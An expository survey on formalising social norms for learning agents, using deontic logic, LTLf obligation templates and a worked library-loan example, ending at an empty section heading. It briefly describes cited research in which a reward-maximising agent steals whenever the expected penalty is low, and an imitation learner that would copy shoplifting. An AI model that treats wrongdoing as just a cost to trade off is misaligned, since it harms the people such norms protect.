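# Representing social norms with temporal and compositional structure in learning agents

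## What a norm is, and what an agent needs to represent one

A social norm is a community's rule about what its members ought to do, ought not to do or may do. The rule still holds when members break it. Norms govern serious matters, such as theft and promises, and small ones too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) mentions norms about how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. Some norms apply to a single moment, like the rule against shouting in a library. Many others concern the order and timing of events. Customers should pay before they leave the shop, and someone who has promised to return a friend's car by noon should return it by then.

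Researchers in logic and artificial intelligence have tried to state such rules precisely enough for a machine to follow and, more recently, to have machines learn them by watching others. They draw on two kinds of logic. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, became a full branch of symbolic logic with Georg Henrik von Wright's work of 1951, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). Temporal logic describes what is true at successive moments, using expressions such as "always" and "until". The agents are programs or robots that learn from experience which actions to take, mostly through numerical rewards, which are rather different from rules.

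### Norms, habits, goals and physical limits

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in some context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that each other follow it. This demand separates norms from preferences. Many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they do demand that others queue for it.

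Habits fail the same test. People brush their teeth in the morning whether or not they expect others to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out. A norm can also be in force when people rarely do what it prescribes. The same entry cites Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone to avoid sharing their prey. On this reading, they were evading a norm they still recognised, and someone counting acts of sharing would have missed it.

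People can usually drop their own goals without wronging anybody. This is a problem for learning agents, because we usually direct their behaviour by giving them numerical goals. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a simulated shop where an agent can buy a trinket for 30 dollars or steal it. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent, getting caught carries a penalty of 100, and each step in the shop carries a penalty of 0.1. An ordinary learning agent will steal whenever the chance of getting caught is below about 30 per cent. It subtracts the 30 and the 100 in the same way, without representing one as a price and the other as a punishment for wrongdoing. A heavier punishment would change the agent's conduct, but the agent would still treat it as just another number to subtract.

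Unlike a physical limit, a norm can be broken and still apply. A "staff only" sign doesn't physically keep people out as a locked door does, but it means the same thing after someone ignores it. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, therefore call norms soft constraints. They quote Meyer and Wieringa's 1993 complaint that people who specified computer systems often just ruled out illegal behaviour, and so had no way to specify what should happen once it occurred.

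People who break a norm are usually blamed or sanctioned. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, whose 2013 account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, treat this accountability as the feature that distinguishes norms from other social practices. Malle and colleagues include in their definition the demand that community members make of each other to comply, but they exclude actual sanctions because a community may never have needed any to uphold a particular norm. Excluding sanctions seems right, and it matters in practice because an agent that recognises norms only by their punishments will miss the ones that everybody obeys.

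### Obligation, prohibition and permission

In deontic logic, O*p* means "it is obligatory that *p*", where *p* is any statement that can be true or false. The other notions are defined from obligation. *p* is prohibited if its negation is obligatory, written O¬*p*, where ¬ means "not". *p* is permitted, written P*p*, if it is not prohibited, so P*p* means ¬O¬*p*. An act is optional if neither doing it nor omitting it is obligatory. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a borrower must return a friend's car by noon with at least as much charge as it had before. Keeping the car past noon is prohibited, and returning it fully charged is optional.

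Necessity works in much the same way, except that whatever is necessary is true, while O*p* does not imply *p*, because people can fail to do what they ought. The scheme also assumes that obligations never conflict. Without that assumption, the same act could be both obligatory and forbidden, so the categories of obligatory, optional and forbidden acts would no longer be mutually exclusive.

Boella and colleagues observe that obligations and prohibitions can be seen as constraints on behaviour, while permissions apparently cannot. The holder of a permission has no way of violating it. A permission is useful when it makes an exception to another norm, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on norm-following agents, uses permissions in that way.

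All of these are regulative norms, which concern what people should or may do. Constitutive norms define what counts as what. Alcaraz, following the philosopher John Searle, gives the example that taking an item from a store without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the store's manager. An agent needs constitutive norms because regulative ones refer to conditions like being "stolen" or "returned", which no sensor detects directly. For example, if someone pushes a library book through the letterbox at midnight, the library has to decide whether that counts as returning it.

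### What human norms demand of a representation

Malle and colleagues draw on how humans represent norms to work out what an artificial agent would have to store. The agent would have to mark each norm as a prescription, a prohibition or a permission, and tie it to a context. When they asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the norms mentioned applied to only one scene. They call this initial research and give no sample size, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but it is plausible that most norms are specific to a context. The agent would then also need to recognise the context, which is a separate problem because context depends on place, time, the kind of event and the roles of the people present.

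Norms also differ in strength. English runs from "it is suggested" to "it is required", and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and people largely agree on the ordering. To capture this, Malle and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing deontic operator with a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. When every available action breaks some norm, an agent can use these numbers to choose the least serious breach. How many people comply is a separate quantity, because the two can come apart: when norms change, strong demand sometimes lingers while compliance declines. (One proposal they cite treats the share of people who comply as the uncertainty around the strength estimate, which sits oddly with keeping the two separate.)

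The norms of a context form connected sets. For instance, when participants saw a picture of a library, the prescriptions they listed formed a network, with a few widely shared norms at its core and less common ones at the edge. Malle and colleagues concede that little is known about how such networks are organised, so this is the vaguest of their requirements.

They list four kinds of evidence from which an agent can learn norms. People state norms outright, on signs or in speech, though less often than one might expect. People also behave in regular ways. Their behaviour has benefits and drawbacks: waiting in line for ice cream is a nuisance, which suggests that something other than desire keeps them there. Finally, people express approval and disapproval, mostly disapproval, since people aren't praised for standing in line. Each source is incomplete. For example, someone who complies with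 a prohibition typically does nothing that an observer could see.

It is an open question whether people store norms as explicit rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possibilities, including sentence-like rules in the head, models that guide skilled action, learned maps of reward and, for some norms, recurring patterns of interaction that no individual mind represents. An artificial agent need not copy people in this respect, and the argument for giving it explicit rules is more of an engineering one. Malle and colleagues argue that an agent that has merely learned to behave acceptably cannot express what it has learned, and that it cannot notice when two norms conflict, because it has no norms to compare.

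### The library loan

One small example contains most of the difficulties. A library lends books on these terms:

- The borrower must bring the book back before the due date.
- The borrower must keep the book dry until it is back.
- A borrower who is late must pay a fine.
- Nobody owes a fine if the library was closed.

The terms form a normative system, a set of norms that apply together and may trigger, override or conflict with one another. The duty to pay arises only when a borrower has missed the deadline, and the library being closed cancels it. The borrower must keep the book dry throughout the loan but needs to return it only once, at any time before the due date. The English wording doesn't specify when the library must have been closed, or for how long, to excuse a late return, so anyone who turns the terms into formulas has to decide.

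### States, rewards and traces

The standard model of a learning agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function P(*s*, *a*, *s′*) giving the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and a reward R(*s*, *a*), the number that the agent receives for taking *a* in *s*. A policy assigns an action to every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, the expected value of

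R(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γR(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²R(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For every state *s* and action *a*, Q-learning estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes *a* in *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves this estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times the highest estimate for any action in the new state.

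Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, assuming that whoever produced the behaviour was acting more or less rationally. The agent can therefore learn bad behaviour from bad examples. Arnold and colleagues point out that an agent that learned this way from their shoplifter would learn to shoplift.

To connect the model to norms, researchers choose a set of atomic propositions, basic conditions that are true or false at each step, such as "the book is back". A labelling function then maps each state to the set of propositions true there. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use this set-up but omit the reward, since their problem does not need one. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) evaluates each proposition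 on a state together with an action, which is convenient for norms about acts such as paying. Either way, one run of behaviour produces a sequence of sets of true propositions, called its trace.

Suppose a library book is due on day 14. The state records the day, where the book and the borrower are, whether the book is dry, and whether the library is open. One borrower returns the book on day 12 and another returns it on day 15. On day 16, both are standing at the desk. Written with the propositions "back", "dry" and "due" (today is the due date), their traces are as follows.

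| Day | Early borrower | Late borrower |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | back, dry | dry |
| 13 | back, dry | dry |
| 14 | back, dry, due | dry, due |
| 15 | back, dry | back, dry |
| 16 | back, dry | back, dry |

On day 16 the two borrowers are in the same state, yet the late one ought to pay and the early one owes nothing. A policy that depends only on the current state can't distinguish them, and neither can a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The borrowers differ in the row for day 14, where "due" is true and "back" is true only for the early borrower. If the library was closed that day, the late borrower may not have to pay, so the agent would also need to remember the closure.

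In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) described the same problem using an agent that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it. They solve it by adding the relevant history to the state. A "returned late" flag would be enough for the borrowers, but they warn that, in general, finding a good set of additions by hand takes considerable cleverness. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, suggests that methods that learn a reward function may be incapable of representing temporally complex norms. The loan example supports this for rewards defined on the plain state, but the objection is much weaker once the state includes the relevant history.

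### Norms built from parts

A language for norms is compositional if the parts of a complex norm, and the way they are combined, determine its meaning. Bacchus and colleagues define their temporal language this way. "A and B" is true of a history exactly when A and B are both true of it; "always A" is true exactly when A has held at every point so far. A few such clauses give meaning to an unlimited number of formulas. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, for example, combines four propositions into the task of reaching A, then B, then C, without D ever being true.

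This representation is attractive because its parts can be reused. An agent that can already evaluate "dry until back" for library books can also handle the rule that a customer must keep a hired suit clean until returning it, even if it has never met that rule before. It needs only a proposition for "clean" and a way to tell when the suit is back at the shop. A table of Q-values for library states can't be reused this way, because no entry in it corresponds to "until".

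Compositionality is a property of the language, so an agent that uses a compositional language can still infer the wrong formula from what it sees. Combining norms also takes as much care as stating each one. If "a late borrower must pay a fine" and "nobody owes a fine if the library was closed" are joined with a plain "and", a late borrower who found the library closed both owes the fine and does not owe it.

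## Building a norm from a trigger, a required condition and a deadline

Many norms about time have three parts: a trigger, a required condition and a deadline. The trigger, such as borrowing a library book, brings a duty into force. The required condition is what the duty demands, such as the book being returned. The deadline is the time by which the condition must be met, or until which it must hold. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can combine these parts using a small set of operators. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a language for specifying computer programs, and researchers have since used it for planning, business processes and norms.

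### The operators of linear temporal logic

An LTL formula starts from atomic propositions and joins them with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"). The logic adds two temporal operators, X ("next") and U ("until"). Three more operators are abbreviations:

- Fφ, "eventually φ", stands for true U φ.
- Gφ, "always φ", stands for ¬F¬φ.
- φ R ψ, "φ releases ψ", stands for ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ).

*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) defines the operators of LTLf, the version of linear temporal logic for finite traces. A proposition is true at step *i* if it is in that step's set of true propositions. Xφ is true at *i* if *i* is not the last step and φ is true at *i* + 1. φ U ψ is true at *i* if ψ is true at some step *j* ≥ *i* and φ is true at every step from *i* up to but not including *j*. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula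 is true at the first step.

The late borrower's trace from day 12 to day 16 was {dry}, {dry}, {dry, due}, {back, dry}, {back, dry}. On day 12, the operators give these results:

| Formula | What makes it true on day 12 | Late borrower |
|---|---|---|
| X back | The book is back on day 13. | False |
| F back | The book is back on day 12 or some later day. | True |
| G dry | The book is dry on day 12 and every later day. | True |
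| dry U back | The book comes back at some point and is dry on every day before that. | True |
| due R ¬back | The book is away up to and including the first day when "due" is true, or to the end if there is no such day. | True |

Release is the least familiar of these operators and the most useful for norms. φ R ψ requires ψ to hold up to and including the first step at which φ is true, or to the end of the trace if φ never becomes true. "Until" is stricter in one respect, because φ U ψ is false if ψ never becomes true.

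These formulas are easy to get wrong. *Little Tricky Logic*, a 2022 study of misconceptions about LTL, asked people to judge whether traces satisfied formulas, and found several recurring errors. Some people may have assumed that a match can skip the beginning of the trace. Under that assumption, the bare formula "back" would be true of the late borrower, but it is false because the book is not back on day 12. Even De Giacomo and Vardi swap the two sides of "until" in their informal explanation, although their formal definition is right. It is therefore worth trying a norm's formula on a few traces before relying on it.

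### Why finite traces suit most norms

Pnueli's original logic describes infinite traces, which suit programs meant to run forever, but loans, shop visits and conversations end. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about business processes, where people expect each run to reach a final state. Finite traces also make it possible to break a duty that has no deadline. Someone watching an infinite trace can never establish that "F back" is false, because the borrower might still return the book later. On a finite trace, it is false if the trace ends before the borrower returns the book.

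Some formulas change meaning between infinite and finite traces. On an infinite trace, GF watered means that someone waters the plant infinitely often. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi show, GFφ and FGφ both mean only that φ is true at the last step. A house-sitter who ignored the plant for a month and watered it on the final day would therefore satisfy GF watered. The "next" operator X also changes. At the last step Xφ is false whatever φ is, so ¬X true can mark the end of the trace. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) gives the converse case, the requirement that every step have a successor, which only an infinite trace can meet.

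### Punctual, maintenance and achievement obligations

*Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes two ways a duty can relate to its deadline. An achievement obligation requires its content to be true at least once before the deadline. The paper's example is a customer who must pay within 30 days of receiving an invoice. A maintenance obligation requires its content to be true the whole time, like the duty to keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening a bank account. *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus* (Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn, 2014) also defines punctual obligations, which are in force at a single moment, when people must fulfil them. The duty to take off one's shoes on entering a mosque is close to a punctual obligation.

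Neither paper uses LTL. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, supply LTLf formulas for all three types. With β for the trigger, α for the content and δ for the deadline, they are:

| Type | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | G(β → α) | F(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance | G(β → (δ R α)) | F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
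| Achievement | G(β → (α R ¬δ)) | F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

A compliance specification is true of exactly the traces that respect the norm, and a violation specification is true of exactly those that break it. The maintenance formula requires α to hold from the trigger up to and including the deadline. The achievement formula is false if the deadline arrives before α happens, but it doesn't directly require α to happen.

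The violation specifications are the negations of the compliance specifications, which all have the form G(β → ψ). "Not always" is the same as "eventually not", so the negation is F¬(β → ψ). A conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, which gives F(β ∧ ¬ψ). For a punctual obligation, ψ is α, so the violation specification is F(β ∧ ¬α). For a maintenance obligation, ψ is δ R α. By the definition of release, its negation is ¬δ U ¬α, which means that α is false at some step and the deadline hasn't come before then. For an achievement obligation, ψ is α R ¬δ. Its negation is ¬α U δ, which is true when the deadline comes and α has not happened beforehand.

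A compliance specification is also true if the trigger never occurs, so someone who has never visited the library complies with its rules on returning books. This is harmless when judging a finished trace but causes trouble when designers reward an agent for compliance. The formulas contain no symbol for obligation. They sort traces into good and bad, and logicians dispute whether that is enough to state what someone ought to do.

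### Two clauses of the library loan

The library's terms require borrowers to bring the book back before the due date and to keep it dry until it is back. Let "borrow" be true only on the day when the borrower takes the book out. The return clause is an achievement obligation with the content "back" and the deadline "due":

G(borrow → (back R ¬due))

The keep-dry clause is a maintenance obligation with the content "dry". Here "back" is the deadline:

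G(borrow → (back R dry))

Suppose three people each borrow a book on day 11 that is due on day 14. The first returns it promptly. The second keeps it dry but returns it late. The third drops it in the bath on day 12, then dries it out and returns it on day 13.

| Day | Prompt borrower | Late borrower | Careless borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | borrow, dry | borrow, dry | borrow, dry |
| 12 | dry | dry | (none) |
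| 13 | back, dry | dry | back, dry |
| 14 | back, dry, due | dry, due | back, dry, due |
| 15 | back, dry | back, dry | back, dry |
| **Return clause** | Complied | Violated | Complied |
| **Keep-dry clause** | Complied | Complied | Violated |

The late borrower breaks the return clause because "back" is false on days 11, 12 and 13 and "due" is true on day 14, so ¬back U due is true on day 11. The careless borrower breaks the keep-dry clause because "dry" is false on day 12, before the book is back. From day 13 on, the careless borrower's trace is identical to the prompt one's, so inspecting the book on the day of return would reveal nothing wrong.

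### Edge cases

If the borrower returns the book on day 14, "back" and "due" become true together. The formula back R ¬due is then false, because "not due" must hold up to and including the day of the return, so the borrower counts as late. This fits the wording "before the due date", but many libraries would accept the book that day. Researchers differ on whether fulfilment in the deadline step is late. The rules of Governatori and colleagues treat it as late. Hashmi and colleagues count the last step at which the duty is in force as on time, and Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, also accept fulfilment in the deadline step.

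One easy repair is to put the deadline a step later, as Governatori and colleagues do with the 30-day invoice, checking for a violation on day 31. Another is to change the formula to α R (¬δ ∨ α), which is false only if the deadline arrives and α has not been true by then, counting the deadline step itself. The maintenance formula needs no repair because it requires the book to be dry on the day it comes back, as the library wants. Otherwise the borrower could get the book wet that day without violating the norm.

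If the deadline never comes, the achievement formula is true whatever the borrower does, so a librarian who forgets to set a due date has imposed no duty to return the book. A maintenance obligation becomes stricter without a deadline, because the required condition has to hold until the trace ends. The formula G(borrow → F back) requires a return without setting a date. On a finite trace, it means that a borrowed book must be back by the end of the trace.

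Traces that stop early cause more trouble for learning agents, because experimenters often cut training episodes off after a fixed number of steps. If recording stops on day 13, the late borrower's trace satisfies the return clause, since "due" has not yet been true. De Giacomo and colleagues handle unfinished traces with four verdicts, taken from earlier work on monitoring software: temporarily satisfied, permanently satisfied, temporarily violated and permanently violated. The late borrower's trace temporarily satisfies the return clause on day 13 and permanently violates it on day 14. "F back" is temporarily violated until the book is returned. By day 13 the prompt borrower has permanently met the duty from this loan, but the whole clause, with its G, is only temporarily satisfied, because the same person could borrow another book and keep it.

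*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) examines a coarser scheme that has only the values true, false and undetermined. Under this scheme, the return clause is undetermined for everyone on day 13. Either scheme is safer than plain LTLf when an episode has been cut short, because plain LTLf treats the recording as complete.

People sometimes do what a duty requires before the duty exists. Hashmi and colleagues call an obligation preemptive if early fulfilment counts. In *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018) warn against letting the record of an old act discharge a new duty of the same kind. In LTLf, whether an earlier act counts depends on the choice of proposition. The operators apply only from the trigger onward, so if "pay" is true only at the moment of payment, last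 month's payment does not discharge this month's bill. If "paid" stays true afterwards, it discharges every later bill too.

Some duties continue after their deadlines. A customer who misses the 30-day deadline must still pay the invoice, but there is no use in delivering a wedding cake after the wedding. Governatori and colleagues classify deadlines by four features: whether the norm persists after the deadline, whether it concerns achievement or maintenance, whether it is an obligation or a permission, and whether it has an explicit sanction. They discard seven of the sixteen combinations as senseless, such as a maintenance obligation that persists after its deadline. Three rules represent the duty to pay the invoice. Receiving the invoice starts an obligation with no end date, payment ends the obligation, and an obligation still in force on day 31 produces a violation. The abstract of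 a companion paper, *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement*, reports checking this typology against a real type of contract.

The achievement formula alone can't represent persistence. It is false for anyone who misses the date, whether they return the book a day later or sell it. Adding G(borrow → F back) as a second norm separates the two cases, because a borrower who returns the book late breaks only the first norm, while one who sells it breaks both. A fine for lateness needs a further norm triggered by the violation.

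### Combining and reusing norms

Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013), in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, define "φ before ψ" as ¬(¬φ U ψ). By the definition of release, this is the same formula as φ R ¬ψ. An achievement obligation therefore amounts to "once β happens, α before δ", and the shop rule "pay before you leave" has the same form as the library's return clause:

G(enter → (pay R ¬leave))

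Their own example is a search-and-rescue robot that, after surveying a room, must notify the other searchers before going to another room. They chose it because the robot's normal plans might not include notifying anybody, so the norm has to add an action as well as forbid one. A robot that never leaves the room satisfies the formula without sending any message. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, use a stricter "before", which a robot fulfils only if both acts happen in the right order. They classify traces that neither fulfil nor violate a norm as neutral. This distinguishes a customer who has paid and left from one who is still browsing, while the LTLf formula is true of both.

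Nesting operators expresses longer sequences. The formula F(A ∧ XF(B ∧ XF C)) is true if A happens, then B at some later step, then C later still. Without the X's, it would also be true if all three happened in the same step.

Whole norms can also nest. Suppose that whenever the library recalls a book during a loan, the borrower must reply before the weekend. This puts an achievement obligation inside a maintenance obligation:

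G(borrow → (back R (recall → (reply R ¬weekend))))

Under this formula, a borrower who receives a recall on Thursday and returns the book on Friday without replying still breaks the norm, because the inner duty to reply started during the loan and nothing has cancelled it. If the formula's author doesn't want this result, replacing "reply" with "reply ∨ back" lets a return count as an answer.

Joining the return and keep-dry clauses with "and" is simpler. They share the trigger "borrow" and both end with "back", so the conjunction is equivalent to a single formula:

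G(borrow → (back R (dry ∧ ¬due)))

A single formula combining the clauses is shorter, but when it is false, it does not show which clause the borrower broke. Separate clauses are better if different breaches have different consequences.

The same templates can be used in very different settings. In a simulated trading game, Neufeld and colleagues require a merchant who starts from home to reach the market before sundown. The violation specification is F(at home ∧ (¬at market U sundown)), which is the library's return clause with three new propositions. Tomic and colleagues make such reuse explicit by writing norms about abstract roles, acts and objects, such as "a buyer must pay with cash", and then specifying which people or robots, behaviours and things these stand for in a particular shop.

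The template also can't express some norms. Dell'Anna and colleagues show that if the trigger, content and deadline are each conditions on a single step, no norm can be obeyed on the trace (*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃) and violated on (*s*₁, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃), which differs only in that the first state lasts one step longer. The template therefore can't express a rule against standing at the counter for two steps in a row. In LTLf, the rule is ¬F(counter ∧ X counter).

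### Two books at once

Suppose a borrower takes out a novel on day 11, due on day 14, and an atlas on day 12, due on day 16. The borrower returns the novel on day 13 but never returns the atlas. With only the propositions "borrow", "back" and "due", this trace satisfies the return clause. Both loans make "borrow" true, and "back" becomes true on day 13, before any "due", so returning the novel also discharges the duty to return the atlas.

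Rearranging the operators won't fix this, because the trace doesn't record which book came back. Deontic logics have had a similar problem with violations. According to *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022), early systems marked a breach with a single proposition meaning "violation", which wasn't specific enough, and later ones added labels for the action or the norm concerned.

One remedy is to give every book its own propositions, such as "novel back" and "atlas back", and repeat the clause for each. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues do this implicitly, using variables for rooms and searchers to abbreviate a list of ordinary formulas. This works well for a building with a dozen rooms, but a library with 10,000 books and 500 members would need five million copies of the return clause, and 500 more for each new book.

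The alternative is to put the persons and objects into the language. With a variable *b* for borrowers and *x* for books, and ∀ meaning "for every", the return clause becomes:

∀*b* ∀*x* G(borrow(*b*, *x*) → (back(*b*, *x*) R ¬due(*b*, *x*)))

This is first-order temporal logic, and its extra expressive power makes automated reasoning much harder. No algorithm can decide, for every formula of the full language, whether some trace satisfies it. Such an algorithm exists for LTLf, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the algorithm can be very slow in the worst case. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* therefore looks for decidable fragments of the first-order language.

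Even with quantifiers, the formula is simply false whether the borrower keeps one book or nine. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, designed a language that counts. Besides ordinary quantified variables it has "costly" variables, written in angle brackets, and the cost of violating a rule is the number of objects for which the rule fails. Their rule against shoplifting is:

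⟨*o*⟩. G¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*))

In their example, a robot is sent to fetch a pair of glasses and a watch but can afford only one of them. Leaving with both unpaid would count as two violations, and leaving with one unpaid would count as one. Counting each item separately seems right for library books too, since someone who already has one overdue book still has a reason to return the others.

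If someone borrows the same book twice, the due date of the earlier loan could fall during the later one and make the borrower look late. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) avoids this by giving each instance of a norm its own deadline, counted from the end of the action that triggered the norm.

### Other ways of writing time

LTL divides time into steps and has no clock, so expressing "within 30 days" requires either a proposition that becomes true when the 30 days are up or a long chain of X (next) operators. Three other families of languages treat time differently.

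Some researchers write norms using explicit time intervals. James Allen's interval relations describe whether one interval comes before another, meets it, overlaps it, falls during it, and so on. Akinkunmi and Babalola argue that norms need such relations because their triggers often last for some time. For example, a driver must not park in a certain place from the moment it starts raining until 15 minutes after the rain stops, and a sweeping robot must start no later than five minutes after the snow stops. A rule that links one time point for the condition to one for the duty can't distinguish the start of the snow from its end. LTLf can mark the last snowy step as snow ∧ X¬snow, so it can express these norms, though awkwardly. Governatori and colleagues also use intervals, but without Allen's full set of relations. They note that checking whether a set of constraints in Allen's system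 is consistent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

Signal temporal logic handles real-valued time and quantities. Its propositions are comparisons such as noise < 50, and its operators carry time bounds, so F with the bound [0, 5] means "within five minutes". It gives both whether a rule is satisfied and the degree of satisfaction. For the rule that noise must stay below 50 decibels for half an hour, the degree is the smallest value of 50 minus the noise level during that time. A peak of 47 decibels gives +3 and a peak of 70 gives −20. A learning agent can use these numbers to tell a near miss from a gross breach, but they measure physical margins, not how serious a breach is. The logic doesn't supply a common scale for comparing noise that is 20 decibels too loud with an action that is two days late.

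Step-by-step definitions also break down in continuous time because there is no next moment. The "next" operator X loses its meaning, and so does a rule that ends an obligation one step after someone fulfils it. In *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic*, Dignum and Kuiper (1998) concluded that the discrete framework could not be fixed, and built a new one on branching, continuous time.

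Regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, can also describe traces. Here a semicolon means "followed by" and a star means "repeated any number of times". Suppose a tenant must sweep the stairs every other week and may also sweep in the weeks between. The pattern (sweep; true)\* describes a week with sweeping followed by a week with anything, repeated. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that LTLf can't express alternating patterns of this kind in general, because it can't track whether a step is odd or even.

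Regular expressions are clumsy because they have no direct "not" or "and". De Giacomo and Vardi therefore combine them with LTLf in linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which allows a regular expression inside a temporal operator. The formula [(true; true)\*] sweep is true if "sweep" holds after every even number of steps, including zero. Deciding whether some trace satisfies an LDLf formula is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTLf. Rotas and turn-taking are the everyday norms most likely to need LDLf's extra expressive power.

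## Norms about violations, repairs and exceptions

The library's third clause requires a late borrower to pay a fine. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect when someone violates another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists a fine for overdue books among its opening examples, along with apologising to a friend one has hurt. The fourth clause is an exception, which cancels the fine if the library was closed. People handle both kinds of clause easily, but the best-known logic of obligation can't represent contrary-to-duty obligations faithfully, and most later systems began as attempts to fix this.

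### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic explains obligation using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Relative to any given world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory in the given world is true in them. Oα ("α is obligatory") is true if α is true in all the acceptable worlds, and Pα ("α is permitted") is true if α is true in at least one of them.

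The logic adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic:

- O(α → β) → (Oα → Oβ). If a conditional is obligatory and so is its first part, then its second part is obligatory too.
- Oα → Pα. Whatever is obligatory is permitted.
- If α is a logical truth, then so is Oα.

The axiom Oα → Pα holds because the logic requires at least one acceptable world. If α is true in all acceptable worlds (Oα), it is therefore true in at least one (Pα). Without this requirement, the set of acceptable worlds could be empty, and then every statement would count as obligatory and none as permitted.

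It follows that if α logically implies β, then Oα implies Oβ. In 1941 Alf Ross noticed that, under this principle, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. This is arguably harmless, since burning the letter still violates the original duty. The same principle causes a more serious problem in a case about murder, described below.

The logic only divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A late borrower who pays the fine and one who refuses are both in unacceptable worlds, and the logic doesn't rank either world above the other.

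### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed how serious this is with four sentences about a man called Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. A good formalisation should preserve both features. With *g* for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three attempts:

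| Sentence | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O*g* | O*g* | O*g* |
| 2 | O(*g* → *t*) | O(*g* → *t*) | *g* → O*t* |
| 3 | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | ¬*g* → O¬*t* |
| 4 | ¬*g* | ¬*g* | ¬*g* |
| **Result** | Contradiction | 3 follows from 1 | 2 follows from 4 |

The first attempt stays closest to the English. Sentences 1 and 2 give O*t* by the first axiom, and sentences 3 and 4 give O¬*t* by ordinary logic. So Jones ought to tell his neighbours and ought not to tell them, which contradicts O*t* → P*t*.

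The second attempt puts the whole of sentence 3 inside the operator. Jones goes in every acceptable world, so "if Jones does not go, he does not tell them" is true in all of them because its first part is false. Sentence 3 then follows from sentence 1 and adds nothing to it. "It ought to be that if Jones does not go, he tells them" also follows from sentence 1, so the formula gives Jones no guidance about what to do if he stays at home.

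In the third attempt, sentence 2 is the one that adds nothing, because Jones does not go and so any conditional that begins "if Jones goes" is true. Making both changes at once leaves both sentences redundant.

The library's terms have the same structure. Borrowers ought to return the book on time and, if they do, ought not to pay a fine. If they don't return it on time, they ought to pay one. Under the first formalisation, an agent reasoning about a late book would conclude both that it must pay the fine and that it must not.

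Dropping the axiom Oα → Pα removes the formal contradiction, but O*t* and O¬*t* both remain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a pair, together with the other principles of the logic, implies that everything is obligatory. Those principles also produce the pragmatic oddity, in which a duty to keep a promise and a duty to apologise for breaking it imply a single duty to keep the promise and apologise for breaking it.

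According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all deontic logicians accept Chisholm's result that a one-place O and an ordinary "if … then" cannot express sentence 3. They still disagree about what to use instead.

### Dating the obligations

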